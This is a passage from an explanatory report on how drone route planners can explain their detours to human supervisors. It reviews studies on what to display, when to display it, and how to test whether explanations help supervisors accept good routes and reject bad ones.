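|---|---|---|---|
| Why not A? | homes under A | A | yes |
| Why not A? | closed zone | C | no |
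| Why not C? | closed zone | C | yes |
| Why not C? | homes under A | A | no |

The drone stops choosing B in all four rows, so the program has to check that the new choice is the route the supervisor asked about. If it checked only whether the choice changed, it would wrongly count the homes as a reason for rejecting C.

A real reason can fail this test when a second reason is enough by itself, as with the two traffic jams. If a crane also blocks A, the drone still flies B when the program removes the homes. The program can then keep the homes and remove the crane. If the drone still avoids A, the answer should include both reasons.

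These tests are exact for a planner with explicit costs and constraints. With a language model, the program has to edit the description instead, and deleting a detail may not remove it from the model's reasoning. When Endo and colleagues tried a more powerful model on the dry floor with the cleaning sign, it assumed the description had left out a film of water too thin to see, and the robot took a detour twice as long. The program should instead replace the detail with a clear alternative, such as "the ground under route A is empty fields".

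A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so testing a reason takes several runs with it and several without. Suppose the model avoids A in 19 of 20 runs when the description mentions homes, and in 18 of 20 when it mentions fields. Mentioning homes then made almost no difference, even though homes sound like a sensible reason. An irrelevant edit, such as changing the colour of the roofs, shows how much the answers vary when nothing important changes.

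Forty runs for one question are too many while a drone is in the air. An operator could run such tests before the system enters service and again after every model change, using detours that supervisors have asked about. During a flight, the planner can usually complete one extra run to check a reason based on its own costs or constraints.

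## Deciding what to show and when

Even a true reason is of little use if the supervisor gets it too late or misses it on a crowded screen. When the clinic drone turns towards the river, the system could give its reason before the turn, during the detour or only in the flight record. It could keep the reason on screen, show it when something changes, or show it only when the pilot asks. The reason could be text, map shading or speech, and could be as short as "avoiding homes" or include every total.

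Explanations take up attention. A pilot who gets a new route every 22 seconds and takes five seconds to read the reason for each would spend nearly a quarter of the time reading. Explaining only on request avoids this, but pilots can ask only about the detours they notice.

A pilot needs to know the reason for a turn well before it happens in order to stop it. *Timing Matters* found that people in a game took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on an explanation. A drone at the cruising speed of Wing's aircraft covers about 75 metres in that time, and a pilot who is looking at another drone would take longer to react. The study also links timing to mental strain, but the evidence is weak because the correlations it reports are between parts of a workload questionnaire, such as effort and frustration, which might well rise and fall together whatever the timing.

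A robot can sometimes warn its supervisor before anything has gone wrong. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) compared a robot that explains a failure after it happens with one that tracks the assumptions about its abilities and surroundings that its task depends on, and can explain the problem as soon as an assumption fails. They conclude from a user study that tracking assumptions is an effective way to generate explanations in advance. A delivery drone could similarly monitor the headwind that limits its range and alert the pilot before it leaves the depot, when another aircraft could still take the package.

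### The situation and the search

Zou's dissertation offers the fullest evidence on what to put on a drone supervisor's screen. It sorts the possible information into seven categories, which fall into three groups:

- *Operational transparency* covers the chosen route, its purpose and its expected outcome, such as how close the drone will come to other aircraft.
- *Engineering transparency* covers the other routes the planner explored, their costs, and the steps of the search.
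- *Domain transparency* covers the limits that apply to any planner or pilot, such as battery range and the required distance between aircraft.

For the clinic delivery, "B avoids the homes and stays clear of the helicopter" is an operational explanation, while a picture of every point the planner examined is an engineering one. The battery's range is relevant to both, since it limits where the drone can fly and where the planner needs to search.

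*Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) explains why a designer might disclose the planner's workings instead of composing an answer for the supervisor. An answer based on a wrong guess about the supervisor's mental model may be meaningless. Disclosure doesn't require that guess, because supervisors can look for whatever they are missing, but they may have to search through far too much detail.

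Showing information also takes computing time. Extracting the complete search while the planner runs can slow the planner considerably. When Zou recorded only the necessary data and reconstructed the search afterwards, the recording slowed the planners by less than 20%. A drone system could therefore save this data on every flight and draw the search only when someone asks to see it.

### Six levels of detail

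To find out how much detail people need to understand a planner, Zou arranged the information in six levels, each of which adds to the one before:

- Level 0: the final route
- Level 1: the area in which the planner may search
- Level 2: the grid or random points that represent this area
- Level 3: the points the planner explored, with the cost of the route through each
- Level 4: the *search tree*, which contains the partial routes the planner built
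- Level 5: an animation of the search

Forty staff and students at Delft took part, none of whom knew path-planning algorithms in detail. Half saw Theta\*, which searches a grid, and half saw Informed RRT\*, which grows a tree towards random points. They could add and remove obstacles and watch the route change. At each level from 1 to 5, they answered the same eight questions about how the planner worked and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Zou left out level 0 because some people in the trial runs ran out of time.

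| Level | Grid planner: correct | Grid planner: confidence | Random planner: correct | Random planner: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 58.5 | 47% | 57.3 |
| 2 | 42% | 63.2 | 53% | 62.4 |
| 3 | 44% | 66.2 | 57% | 65.3 |
| 4 | 49% | 70.3 | 61% | 69.5 |
| 5 | 54% | 75.2 | 63% | 72.8 |

People understood more as detail increased, but the gains from one level to the next were small. For the random planner, only levels 1 and 5 differed significantly in accuracy. For the grid planner, levels 4 and 5 both beat level 1. Confidence rose much more consistently than accuracy, and it rose for wrong answers too. A supervisor who feels well informed by a detailed display may therefore be mistaken.

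Some of the improvement may also come from practice. Everyone saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times, and no comparison group repeated the questions without getting new information.

More information sometimes made people's answers worse. At level 3, six of the 20 people with the grid planner correctly answered a question about the points it explores. At level 4, only one did. Many people chose an answer about regions rather than points because the display coloured whole grid squares, although the planner explored only their centres. Level 4 did help with a question about the search tree, where correct answers rose from 12 to 18.

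People with the random planner also had trouble with the question about the search tree. Twelve answered it correctly at level 1 but only seven at level 3, when they could see the random points and the explored points but not the tree that connected them. Once the tree appeared, the number rose to 15. Zou suggests that people become confused when new information contradicts their expectations without explaining why. This is a reason to avoid intermediate levels in a drone display. Zou considers levels 2 and 3 largely redundant and level 4 a good compromise.

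None of the eight questions covered why the planner chose one route over another, so someone could answer all of them correctly without knowing that the clinic drone was avoiding homes.

### What controllers and drone experts wanted

Zou next asked twelve licensed air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts, from Europe and China, to rate how useful it would be to have each of 20 pieces of information on the screen. They imagined a medical drone that has to cross the path of a landing aircraft near Rotterdam airport. In a second version, the planner could find no safe route, and in a third, there were several drones.

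Both groups rated operational information significantly higher than engineering information (p < 0.01 in each group). One controller wanted to know why the system had chosen a route and what its disadvantages were, but not how the system had found it. A drone expert feared that showing the inner workings would cause "an information overload".

Wind speed and direction turned out to be the least useful of the drone's limits to show. Zou suggests showing what the wind prevents, such as an area the drone cannot safely enter. In the clinic example, this would mean marking route B as out of range on the windy day instead of covering the map with wind arrows.

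Participants also found it less useful to see the expected outcome of the route the drone was following before it changed course. Zou proposes showing the direct line to the destination instead and marking where that line would bring the drone too close to another aircraft. This assumes in advance that the supervisor's foil is the shortest route.

The controllers rated information about the planner's workings significantly more useful after a failure than in busy traffic, but the drone experts' ratings did not differ significantly between scenarios. Participants judged the failure scenario from written descriptions alone, because Zou left it out of the later round, when they saw pictures of the displays.

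People surveyed generally wanted less information about the planner in busy traffic. But conflicts are also more likely then, and Zou points out that supervisors may need more support just when they want a cleaner screen. The survey measured preferences, so it can't establish how much support supervisors need.

There was little agreement on when to show each item. Every participant chose a trigger for each of 14 displays, which gave 168 choices in each group:

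| When to show it | Controllers | Drone experts |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 31 | 24 |
| Automatically, when relevant | 27 | 49 |
| After a click on the map | 14 | 11 |
| After a click on an aircraft | 43 | 21 |
| After switching it on for the whole map | 17 | 48 |
| Never | 36 | 15 |

Zou attributes the difference to habit, since controllers already use screens that link information to a particular aircraft. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they rated the information, so one set of displays could probably serve both if people could choose how to call them up.

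### Supervising against the clock

The *closest point of approach* is where two aircraft will be nearest to each other if both continue as predicted. It is hard to judge by eye when one aircraft is much faster than the other. Suppose the drone is flying east along the river at 30 metres per second while a helicopter heads for the clinic. The helicopter is 2 km east and 3 km north of the drone, flying south at 60 metres per second. Their paths cross 2 km ahead of the drone, and the helicopter will reach the crossing 17 seconds before the drone, which may look safe on a map.

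To find the closest approach, let r be the helicopter's position relative to the drone and v its velocity relative to the drone. If both hold their course and speed, then:

time = −(r · v) / |v|²

distance at that time = |r + v × time|

Here r is (2,000, 3,000) metres and v is (−30, −60) metres per second. The closest approach is 240,000 / 4,500, or about 53 seconds, away, at a distance of about 450 metres. If the rule requires 1 km of separation, one of them has to change course.

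Zou tested this information in a simulator, along with other displays condensed from the original 20 into eight buttons. Sixteen staff and students at Delft, all drone experts or researchers in drone traffic, supervised 8 or 16 drones near Rotterdam airport. They had to keep the drones at least 1 km from three or four crewed aircraft and delay them as little as possible. Each person completed eight five-minute runs. In half of them, the planner failed to find a safe route for one drone, and the participant had to take over.

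Participants used the display of the closest point of approach on the planned route most, and rated it the most useful. They kept it on significantly longer than the waypoint details, the battery range or the planner's explored area. Many also kept on the equivalent display for the direct line to the destination, but all 16 opened the detailed figures more often for the planned route. They opened those figures less during failures, when they were busy, and some complained about the number of clicks. Printing the distance and time beside the mark on the map would be better.

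Participants left two other displays on significantly longer in runs with a failure. One showed the area the drone could still reach on its battery, and the other showed the area the planner had explored. When nothing failed, doubling the number of drones made no significant difference, which suggests that people looked into the planner because it had failed, not because they had more drones to watch.

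Participants wanted to see where the planner had looked, but not how it had searched. They used the step-by-step replay in only 8 of 128 runs. The cause of a failure was often a new crewed aircraft on the map whose route crossed the drone's. Participants often overlooked the messages in the corner of the screen that announced these changes. Zou concludes that highlighting the change on the map may explain a failure better than showing the search.

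Fifteen of the 16 participants resolved the simpler failure with either planner, and 11 or 12, depending on the planner, resolved the harder one. A drone came within 1 km of a crewed aircraft only once, when a participant who wanted it to finish its mission refused to order it to land.

In the harder failure, some people repeatedly took control of the drone and handed it back, hoping the planner would now find a route. Zou suggests the system should keep checking and display a prompt when it finds one. Pilots would then know that if there is no prompt, the planner has not found a route. One participant, who had regretted handing back control, also asked to preview the planner's route before doing so.

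All eight buttons were available in every run, so the experiment shows which ones people used but not whether the information improved their decisions. Studies that vary the amount of information are better evidence of that. Zou cites a ship experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues as one of several in which more transparency improved awareness and performance without increasing workload. Zou also lists it among those in which decisions may take longer, because people need time to take in the extra information. A delay of a few seconds matters more for a drone 53 seconds from a helicopter than for a ship that has minutes to turn.

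Zou reports that air traffic controllers in ARTIMATION, a European project, preferred the simplest of three displays, which gave only the proposed solution, because they had little time. They thought the fuller versions would be useful in training and wanted them hidden but accessible during real operations.

### Random points or a grid

People answered significantly more questions correctly about the random planner than about Theta\* (p = 0.004), although Zou had expected the random planner to be harder to understand because nobody can predict where it will search next. It produced a different route each time they ran it, so they could see that it was searching at random. Theta\* always gave the same route, but its straight paths misled some people into thinking that it checked only the corners of obstacles.

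In the simulator, Zou compared Informed RRT\*, which plans by random sampling, with a newer grid planner called Zeta\*-SIPP. Ten of the 16 participants preferred Informed RRT\*, and workload was significantly lower with it in the harder failure (p = 0.044). The reason may be what each planner leaves on the screen when it fails.

The random planner adds a branch to its tree only if the drone can fly it without a conflict, so even an incomplete tree contains usable pieces of route. In one failure, a headwind kept all the branches to the left from crossing the protected strip around a crewed aircraft's path, which suggested that the pilot should try the right. The grid planner starts with the direct line and tests wider and wider detours until the best remaining one is free of conflicts. If it finds no conflict-free route, the area it explored gives little indication of which way to turn.

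The comparison has weaknesses. The correct answers to the quiz differed between the planners, so the questions about the random planner may have been easier. Something other than the display may also explain why pilots had a lower workload with that planner. As a drone's battery drains, the area it can reach shrinks, and the same number of random points covers that area more densely. The random planner therefore becomes more likely to find a route on a later attempt, which would reduce the pilot's work.

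An incomplete tree can also mislead, because a gap may mean either that the way is blocked or that few random points fell there. In the experiment, the planner stopped after 200 points or when its tree had 150 nodes. Zou chose these limits so that the planner would fail in the same situations as the grid planner. A display could reduce the risk of misreading a gap by marking branches that hit an obstacle differently from areas the planner never tried.

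Six participants preferred the grid planner to the random one because they disliked randomness and valued the best possible route. Zou suggests using the grid planner by default and letting the pilot switch to the random planner if the grid planner fails. The pilot could also tell the random planner which direction to explore first.

### Adapting to the person

The buttons in Zou's simulator let each person control the display. This avoids surprises, but a busy pilot may forget to switch on something important. Automatic display saves the pilot from having to choose, but information that appears and disappears unexpectedly can be distracting. Zou recommends letting the pilot choose in routine operation and displaying critical information automatically in an emergency, but did not compare these arrangements.

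Research on indoor robots goes further towards automating this choice. Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026) describe a robot librarian that may stop, take a different path or ask for help when a chair or a person is in its way. They treat each of these events as an occasion for an explanation. A drone could use similar triggers to send a message for an unexpected turn but not for an ordinary flight.

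*Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Krivić and Canal, 2024) treats an explanation as one more action for the robot to plan. The planner chooses the explanation's content, timing and medium along with the robot's other actions. Because a person's preferences are uncertain, the planner represents them as probabilities. For example, if a pilot probably wants early warnings, a drone could schedule its message before the turn.

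People's preferences are clearer about medium than about timing. *Explainable Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, 2025) reports a user study in which people preferred pictures and text together in most situations, because the combination gave the most information. Zou argues that maps are good for showing how things relate in space and time, text for stating rules and figures, and speech for reaching people who are busy looking at something else. For route C, the map could show the closed zone with the label "until four o'clock". Speech seems a poor fit for routine messages from 32 drones. Even with the single guide robot described earlier, the version with the most frequent updates was not the most popular.

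Halilovic had not yet determined how the timing and detail of explanations affect understanding, satisfaction and trust, and planned further studies. In AIhub's *Interview with Amar Halilovic* (2025), Halilovic says that people's expectations of explanations change with the situation, and that the next step is for robots to learn from feedback and adjust as they go.

A control-room system that learns from feedback needs limits. If a pilot closes ten messages about homes without reading them, the system might learn to stop sending messages. That would save time, but it could also suppress a message about a newly closed zone. The system could safely learn how a pilot likes to receive routine reasons, but it should always display new hard constraints and predicted conflicts.

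Designers should also be careful about adapting the route itself to the supervisor, because advice that always suits the supervisor might encourage complacency. Zou describes another air traffic project, MAHALO, in which controllers accepted advice more readily when it matched their own way of working than when it was more transparent.

### Choosing a display

The following table applies these results to a drone supervisor's screen. Zou proposed marking the cause of a failure on the map and prompting the pilot when a route appears. Both ideas came from the experiment, which did not test them.

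| Situation | Show without being asked | Keep available on request | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine detour | The route and its purpose in a few words | The expected route and its costs; the battery range | Zou's survey, in which both groups valued operational information above the search |
| Complex encounter with other aircraft | The closest point of approach on the planned route, with its distance and time | The same for the direct route; the wind's effect on the drone | Zou's simulator experiment, in which this was the most used display |
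| Planner failure | What changed, marked on the map; the battery range; the area the planner explored; a prompt when a route appears | A replay of the search, mainly for training and later review | Zou's simulator experiment, in which people turned to the range and explored area but rarely to the replay |

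## Testing whether supervisors decide better

To test whether an explanation improves a supervisor's decisions, researchers have to include some bad routes among the planner's proposals and count how many of the bad ones people approve. Many studies instead ask people whether they liked the explanation or felt they understood it, but people can answer yes to both and still approve a bad route.

### Four different outcomes

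| Outcome | Typical question | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with this explanation?" | The person liked it but learned nothing |
| Felt understanding | "Do you understand why the drone took B?" | The person is mistaken |
| Correct prediction | "Which route will the drone take next?" | The person foresees a bad route and approves it |
| Correct acceptance or rejection | "Will you let the drone fly this route?" | The test had too few bad routes to reveal a problem |

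In the map study with 19 participants described earlier, the explanation with the highest median satisfaction led to no better guesses than travel times alone. Asking people whether they understood is no more reliable than asking whether they were satisfied. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had pairs of students move objects with a team of nine robots, then rate on a five-point scale whether they had understood how and why the robots behaved as they did. The students may have believed they understood when they didn't. In Zou's quiz on path planning, confidence rose with extra detail even when the answers were wrong.

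A prediction question is a better check, provided that a likely misunderstanding would lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the drone has another delivery with the same three routes, but only 0.5 km of route A now passes over homes. A's total is 4.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.0, which is below B's 5.2, and C is still closed, so the drone flies A. Someone who has learned only that "it avoids homes" will predict B. The original delivery could not have exposed this mistake, because when A crosses 1 km of homes, both that belief and the real weights lead to B.

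A supervisor who predicts the drone's route correctly can still make a bad decision. When the festival crowd gathers on the river bank, a supervisor who knows the weights will correctly predict that the drone will fly B, but would be wrong to approve it.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose an operator tests its explanations on 20 proposals, of which 16 are good and 4 are bad:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
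|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Both groups decide correctly 16 times, but the group with explanations accepts three times as many bad routes. Counting only acceptances would make the explanations look successful, because acceptances rise from 14 to 18.

The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad proposals is more informative. With explanations, people accept 94% of the good proposals and 75% of the bad ones, a gap of 19 percentage points. Without explanations, they accept 81% and 25%, a gap of 56 points. An explanation that helps people tell good routes from bad ones widens the gap, while one that only makes them more agreeable raises both rates.

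The total score also depends on how many bad routes the researchers include. If only one proposal in 100 were bad and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people with explanations would decide correctly 93% of the time and people without them 81%. The explanations would then look like a clear improvement, even though people who had them would still accept three quarters of the bad routes. A study should therefore report the acceptance rates for good and bad routes separately.

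It should also take account of how serious each mistake is. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) used time penalties in a simulated search of buildings, in which a robot advised people to wear light or heavy armour. Wearing heavy armour needlessly wasted 4 seconds. Wearing light armour in a building with gunmen saved those 4 seconds but caused an injury that took 20 seconds to recover from, a net loss of 16 seconds. A missed danger was therefore four times as serious as a false alarm. At that ratio, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed danger as 4, the mistakes in the invented example add up to 13 with explanations (1 + 3 × 4) and 7 without (3 + 1 × 4). For a drone flying over a crowd, the ratio could be much higher.

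### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

Some of the best evidence on decisions comes from experiments linked to the US Army. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a favourite plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent.

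As transparency increased, people performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. This was encouraging because earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but also slowed people down and increased their workload.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that more information could also do harm. Participants, whose average age was 21, supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Over three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could catch the mistakes by comparing each proposal with messages from their commander. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission.

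Each of three groups had 20 people. The first saw only the proposals. The second also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third also saw the reason and how many hours ago the information had arrived.

| Average per person | Proposal only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
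| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

Without reasons, people accepted more than half of the bad proposals. A short reason cut this to about a fifth (p = 0.001), but adding the age of the information raised it to 44% (p = 0.016). Total scores improved much less, from 14.1 to 15.7, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Two thirds of the proposals were good, and all three groups accepted nearly all of those.

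The group that caught the most mistakes gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings. These participants rated its usability significantly lower than both other groups did, and they trusted it significantly less than the group with the most information did. Choosing a version by its ratings would therefore have meant rejecting the one that led to the best decisions.

Showing people the reasons did not interfere with their other work. Wright and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between groups, whether they measured it by questionnaire or eye tracking. People in every group spotted about 45 threats, and those who saw a reason but not how old it was raised fewer false alarms than those who saw no reason.

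The reason the age did harm is less clear. Wright and colleagues added it to make people think about the quality of the information, but it didn't show how reliable a report was. Someone who learned that a bomb warning was four hours old still had to guess whether it was out of date. The team's related analysis, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), suggests that people given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most information were probably overwhelmed. The remedies would differ, since a complacent supervisor needs a reason to look more closely and an overwhelmed one needs less to read.

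The experiment also shows why researchers should test prediction and decisions separately. Participants answered questions about what would happen to the convoy next, and their scores tended to rise with each addition of information (p = 0.041 for the trend). The group that saw the age of the reports scored highest on average but accepted more than twice as many bad proposals as the group that saw only the reason. The comparison with route prediction is loose because the questions were about threats to the convoy, not which route RoboLeader would propose.

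In a second experiment, people saw not only the dangers on their current route, as before, but also what they might encounter on the proposed one. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people who could compare the routes themselves had less need of them. Showing the age of the reports again seemed to encourage complacency, as people performed worse and decided faster.

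### When the drone is wrong about what it sees

The RoboLeader participants saw messages that could contradict a bad proposal. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied a harder case, in which a drone's explanation repeats the drone's mistake. They showed each of 78 people recruited online one of five 90-second videos of their DroneResponse system on a search mission. Seven people with drone experience, including licensed pilots, watched all five.

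In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts accepted the false report of a person, and viewers were right about 23% of what was happening in the mission. In another video, a drone correctly recognised mist and flew lower and slower, and viewers were right about 62.5% of what was happening.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. But every video included some account of what the drone was doing, so we cannot know how many people would have made the same mistake without one. The two videos also showed different events. Ten comments on the false sighting mentioned trouble recognising objects in the drone's video, but only one comment on the mist did. About 81% of the online viewers of the false sighting had checked the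 drone's video or wanted to, so some may have tried to verify the report and been unable to.

The videos also gave some evidence about how much detail to show. When two drones acted at once, 64% of viewers understood both events if the screen showed only a few words beside each drone, compared with 48% if it showed a larger box that included changes in speed and altitude. Each figure comes from a different video and a small group, and the researchers report no significance test. Still, the result fits the viewers' most common written complaint, which was that things happened too fast.

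Median workload was 66 in the video of the false sighting, and 86 and 84.5 in the two videos where two drones acted at once and one was wrong. In those two videos, only about a fifth of the online viewers looked at both drones' cameras. This is a serious problem for explanations that the supervisor has to check. A pilot with 32 drones could confirm one report by looking at the picture, but probably not several in the same minute.

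When a blinking icon signaled a drone failure and a request for manual control, six of the seven experts did notice and would have taken over.

### Facts before advice

A supervisor may find it easier to spot bad advice after forming an independent view of the situation. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested this with members of the public who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. Their job was to approve or abort a probe's landing. The task had four steps:

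1. Some participants saw the conditions for the landing, namely the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry. Others saw none of this, and a third group also answered questions about it.
2. Everyone saw six charts of the proposed trajectory, covering matters such as speed and heating. Half had to rate each chart as good, bad or "maybe".
3. Each participant made a first decision.
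4. The computer gave its recommendation, and the participant made a final decision.

In one experiment with 90 people, the computer was always right. People who knew the conditions made better first decisions, agreeing with the computer about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who didn't. After seeing its recommendation, every group agreed with it about 90% of the time. An operator who tested only with a perfect system would conclude that knowing the conditions made no difference to the final decisions.

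In another experiment, also with 90 people, the computer was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. Knowing the conditions significantly reduced agreement with its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006), although people who knew them still agreed with about 40% of those recommendations. The effect on agreement was no longer significant when right and wrong recommendations were combined (p = 0.08), because knowing the conditions also tended to raise agreement with the right ones.

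Rating the charts had no significant effect on final decisions in either experiment. It made people work through the computer's proposal, but they needed the landing conditions to see when the computer was likely to fail. For the clinic delivery, asking a pilot to rate route B's length and battery use would probably do little to alert them to the festival crowd. A note about the festival might, though it would take some of the pilot's attention. Participants who saw the landing conditions reported more effort and mental demand, and they had no time limit.

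People can find it hard to move away from advice they see first, even when they distrust it. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, had 247 people check and correct truck routes proposed by four programs, whose plans achieved between 40% and 100% of the best possible result. People trusted the worst program significantly less than the perfect one, but their corrected plans were significantly worse with every imperfect program than with the perfect one, even when the program achieved 80%. Frame and colleagues suspect that people stayed too close to the plan they were given. However, nobody planned routes without a program, so the corrected plans may have been worse simply because repairing a poor plan is harder than approving a perfect one.

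The experiment also compared ways of explaining the programs, but the reported results cover only which ones people preferred and felt they understood. Even the preferences were inconsistent. A written description was the most popular choice in a ranking, but in their own comments people most often favoured worked examples in tables.

Trust ratings are therefore a weak substitute for observed decisions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* provides further evidence from two experiments with an automated aid, in which people's trust had only a fairly low correlation with whether they followed the aid's recommendations. One form of transparency brought no benefit.

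### When an explanation does worse than none

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared long explanations, short explanations and no explanation. A *BDI agent* is a program that chooses its actions using beliefs about the world, goals ("desires") and plans it has committed to ("intentions"). Its choices form a tree in which some branches list steps the agent must complete and others list alternatives from which it picks one.

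Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, visit a colleague called Ann, or go to a shop. It picks up its own card and heads for the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
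- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program discards everything that would be equally true of both choices. It keeps only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the program finds every action the agent could have taken at that point and keeps any reason that helps rule out at least one of them.

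Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations. The typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten parts, so the difference in length increased with the complexity of the decision.

Winikoff then tested the answers on people recruited online. The study kept 104 of 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions side by side.

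| Scenario | Preferred explanation | Significant differences in belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pancakes) | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 2 (pancakes) | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 3 (pancakes) | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| 4 (drone) | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| 5 and 6 (drone) | No clear preference | None |

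In scenarios 3 and 4, people's preferences again did not match the explanation's effect. They preferred the full explanation when they compared the two, but those who had received it were less confident in the system than those who had received no explanation.

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a five-point scale. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. People who saw contrastive explanations did not rate the explanations' quality higher, and they felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios. With six comparisons, that single result (p = 0.04) could easily be chance.

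Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. The alternative chosen for comparison may explain why people sometimes preferred the full explanation. In scenario 3, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation said why it had not tossed the pancake instead. That explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which readers who had never thought of tossing it may have wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

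Winikoff found that an explanation can be worse than none because it can lower people's confidence in a sound decision. The results don't show whether it would also make them worse supervisors, since participants did not accept or reject anything. Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so any loss of confidence counted against the explanation. If some of the actions had been wrong, the same loss of confidence might have helped people catch them. The group that performed best with RoboLeader also rated it lowest.

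### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments probably differ in large part because people could check some explanations more easily than others. RoboLeader's short reason named a danger that people could compare with their commander's messages. The landing conditions revealed the weather in which the computer failed. The mistaken drone, however, reported a person where there was none, and viewers could check this only against a video in which many found it hard to recognise objects. Explanations seem most likely to help when they direct a supervisor to a fact from an independent source.

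Experience does not reliably protect supervisors from misplaced trust. Five of the seven drone experts accepted the false sighting. In the truck experiment, people who described themselves as familiar with route planning trusted the programs more and did worse (r = −0.23 with performance). These online participants rated their own familiarity, so the result may reflect overconfidence more than expertise. Professional dispatchers or pilots might do better, particularly if they know the area or have seen the planner fail.

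Time pressure also varied widely. The Mars and truck tasks had no time limit. RoboLeader's participants had many other things to watch, but once they acknowledged a proposal, the simulation paused until they decided, which took about eight seconds on average. For a drone pilot who gets a new route every 22 seconds, eight seconds would be more than a third of the available time, and the other drones would keep flying.

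The agents in these experiments were also wrong more often than any drone operator would accept in service. They erred in 37.5% of missions in the study by Mercado and colleagues, a third of proposals in the one by Wright and colleagues, and 40% of landings in the second Mars experiment. People who see an error every few minutes stay alert for the next one, but a supervisor who has seen none for a month may stop checking for errors.

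Whether reasons are worth giving also depends on how rare errors are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad and that people behave as they did with RoboLeader. Without reasons, they would accept about five of the bad proposals and reject 70 good ones. With short reasons, they would accept about two bad ones and reject 91 good ones. Short reasons would therefore lead to about six extra needless rejections for each additional bad route stopped. That is worthwhile if a bad route endangers people, but not if it only wastes battery. However, the increase in needless rejections was not statistically significant, so the true ratio could be lower or higher.

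### A minimum test for a drone operator

An operator can test its explanations in a simulator before relying on them. Such a test needs at least six things:

1. *The right people.* Participants should be the pilots who will do the job, or people with the same training, and the operator should assign them to groups at random.
2. *A group without explanations.* Every group should see the same map, messages and proposed routes, so that only the explanation differs.
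3. *Planted errors.* Most proposals should be good, but some should be bad in ways that a pilot could discover from the information on hand.
4. *A realistic workload.* Pilots should have as many other drones to watch as they would in service.
5. *Separate counts.* The operator should record how many good routes people reject, how many bad ones they accept, how long they take and what they miss on other flights.
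6. *Prediction questions and ratings at the end.* Asking earlier might alert people to what the test is about.

The planted errors should differ in kind, because an explanation may expose one and conceal another. For the clinic delivery, they could include:

| Proposed route | What the planner has wrong | How a pilot could find out | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Its map has no entry for the festival crowd | A police message | Reject B |
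| A | Someone entered the range as 5 km instead of 6 km | The drone's data sheet | Correct the range and fly B |
| B | Its map still shows homes under A that are gone | A recent aerial photograph | Fly A |

In all three cases, a faithful explanation would repeat the planner's mistake, so the test would show whether pilots check the reason they are given or stop checking once they have one.

Errors should be rare enough to keep the test realistic, which requires long sessions. At one route every 22 seconds, a two-hour session includes about 327 proposals. If one in 50 is bad, each pilot encounters six or seven planted errors.

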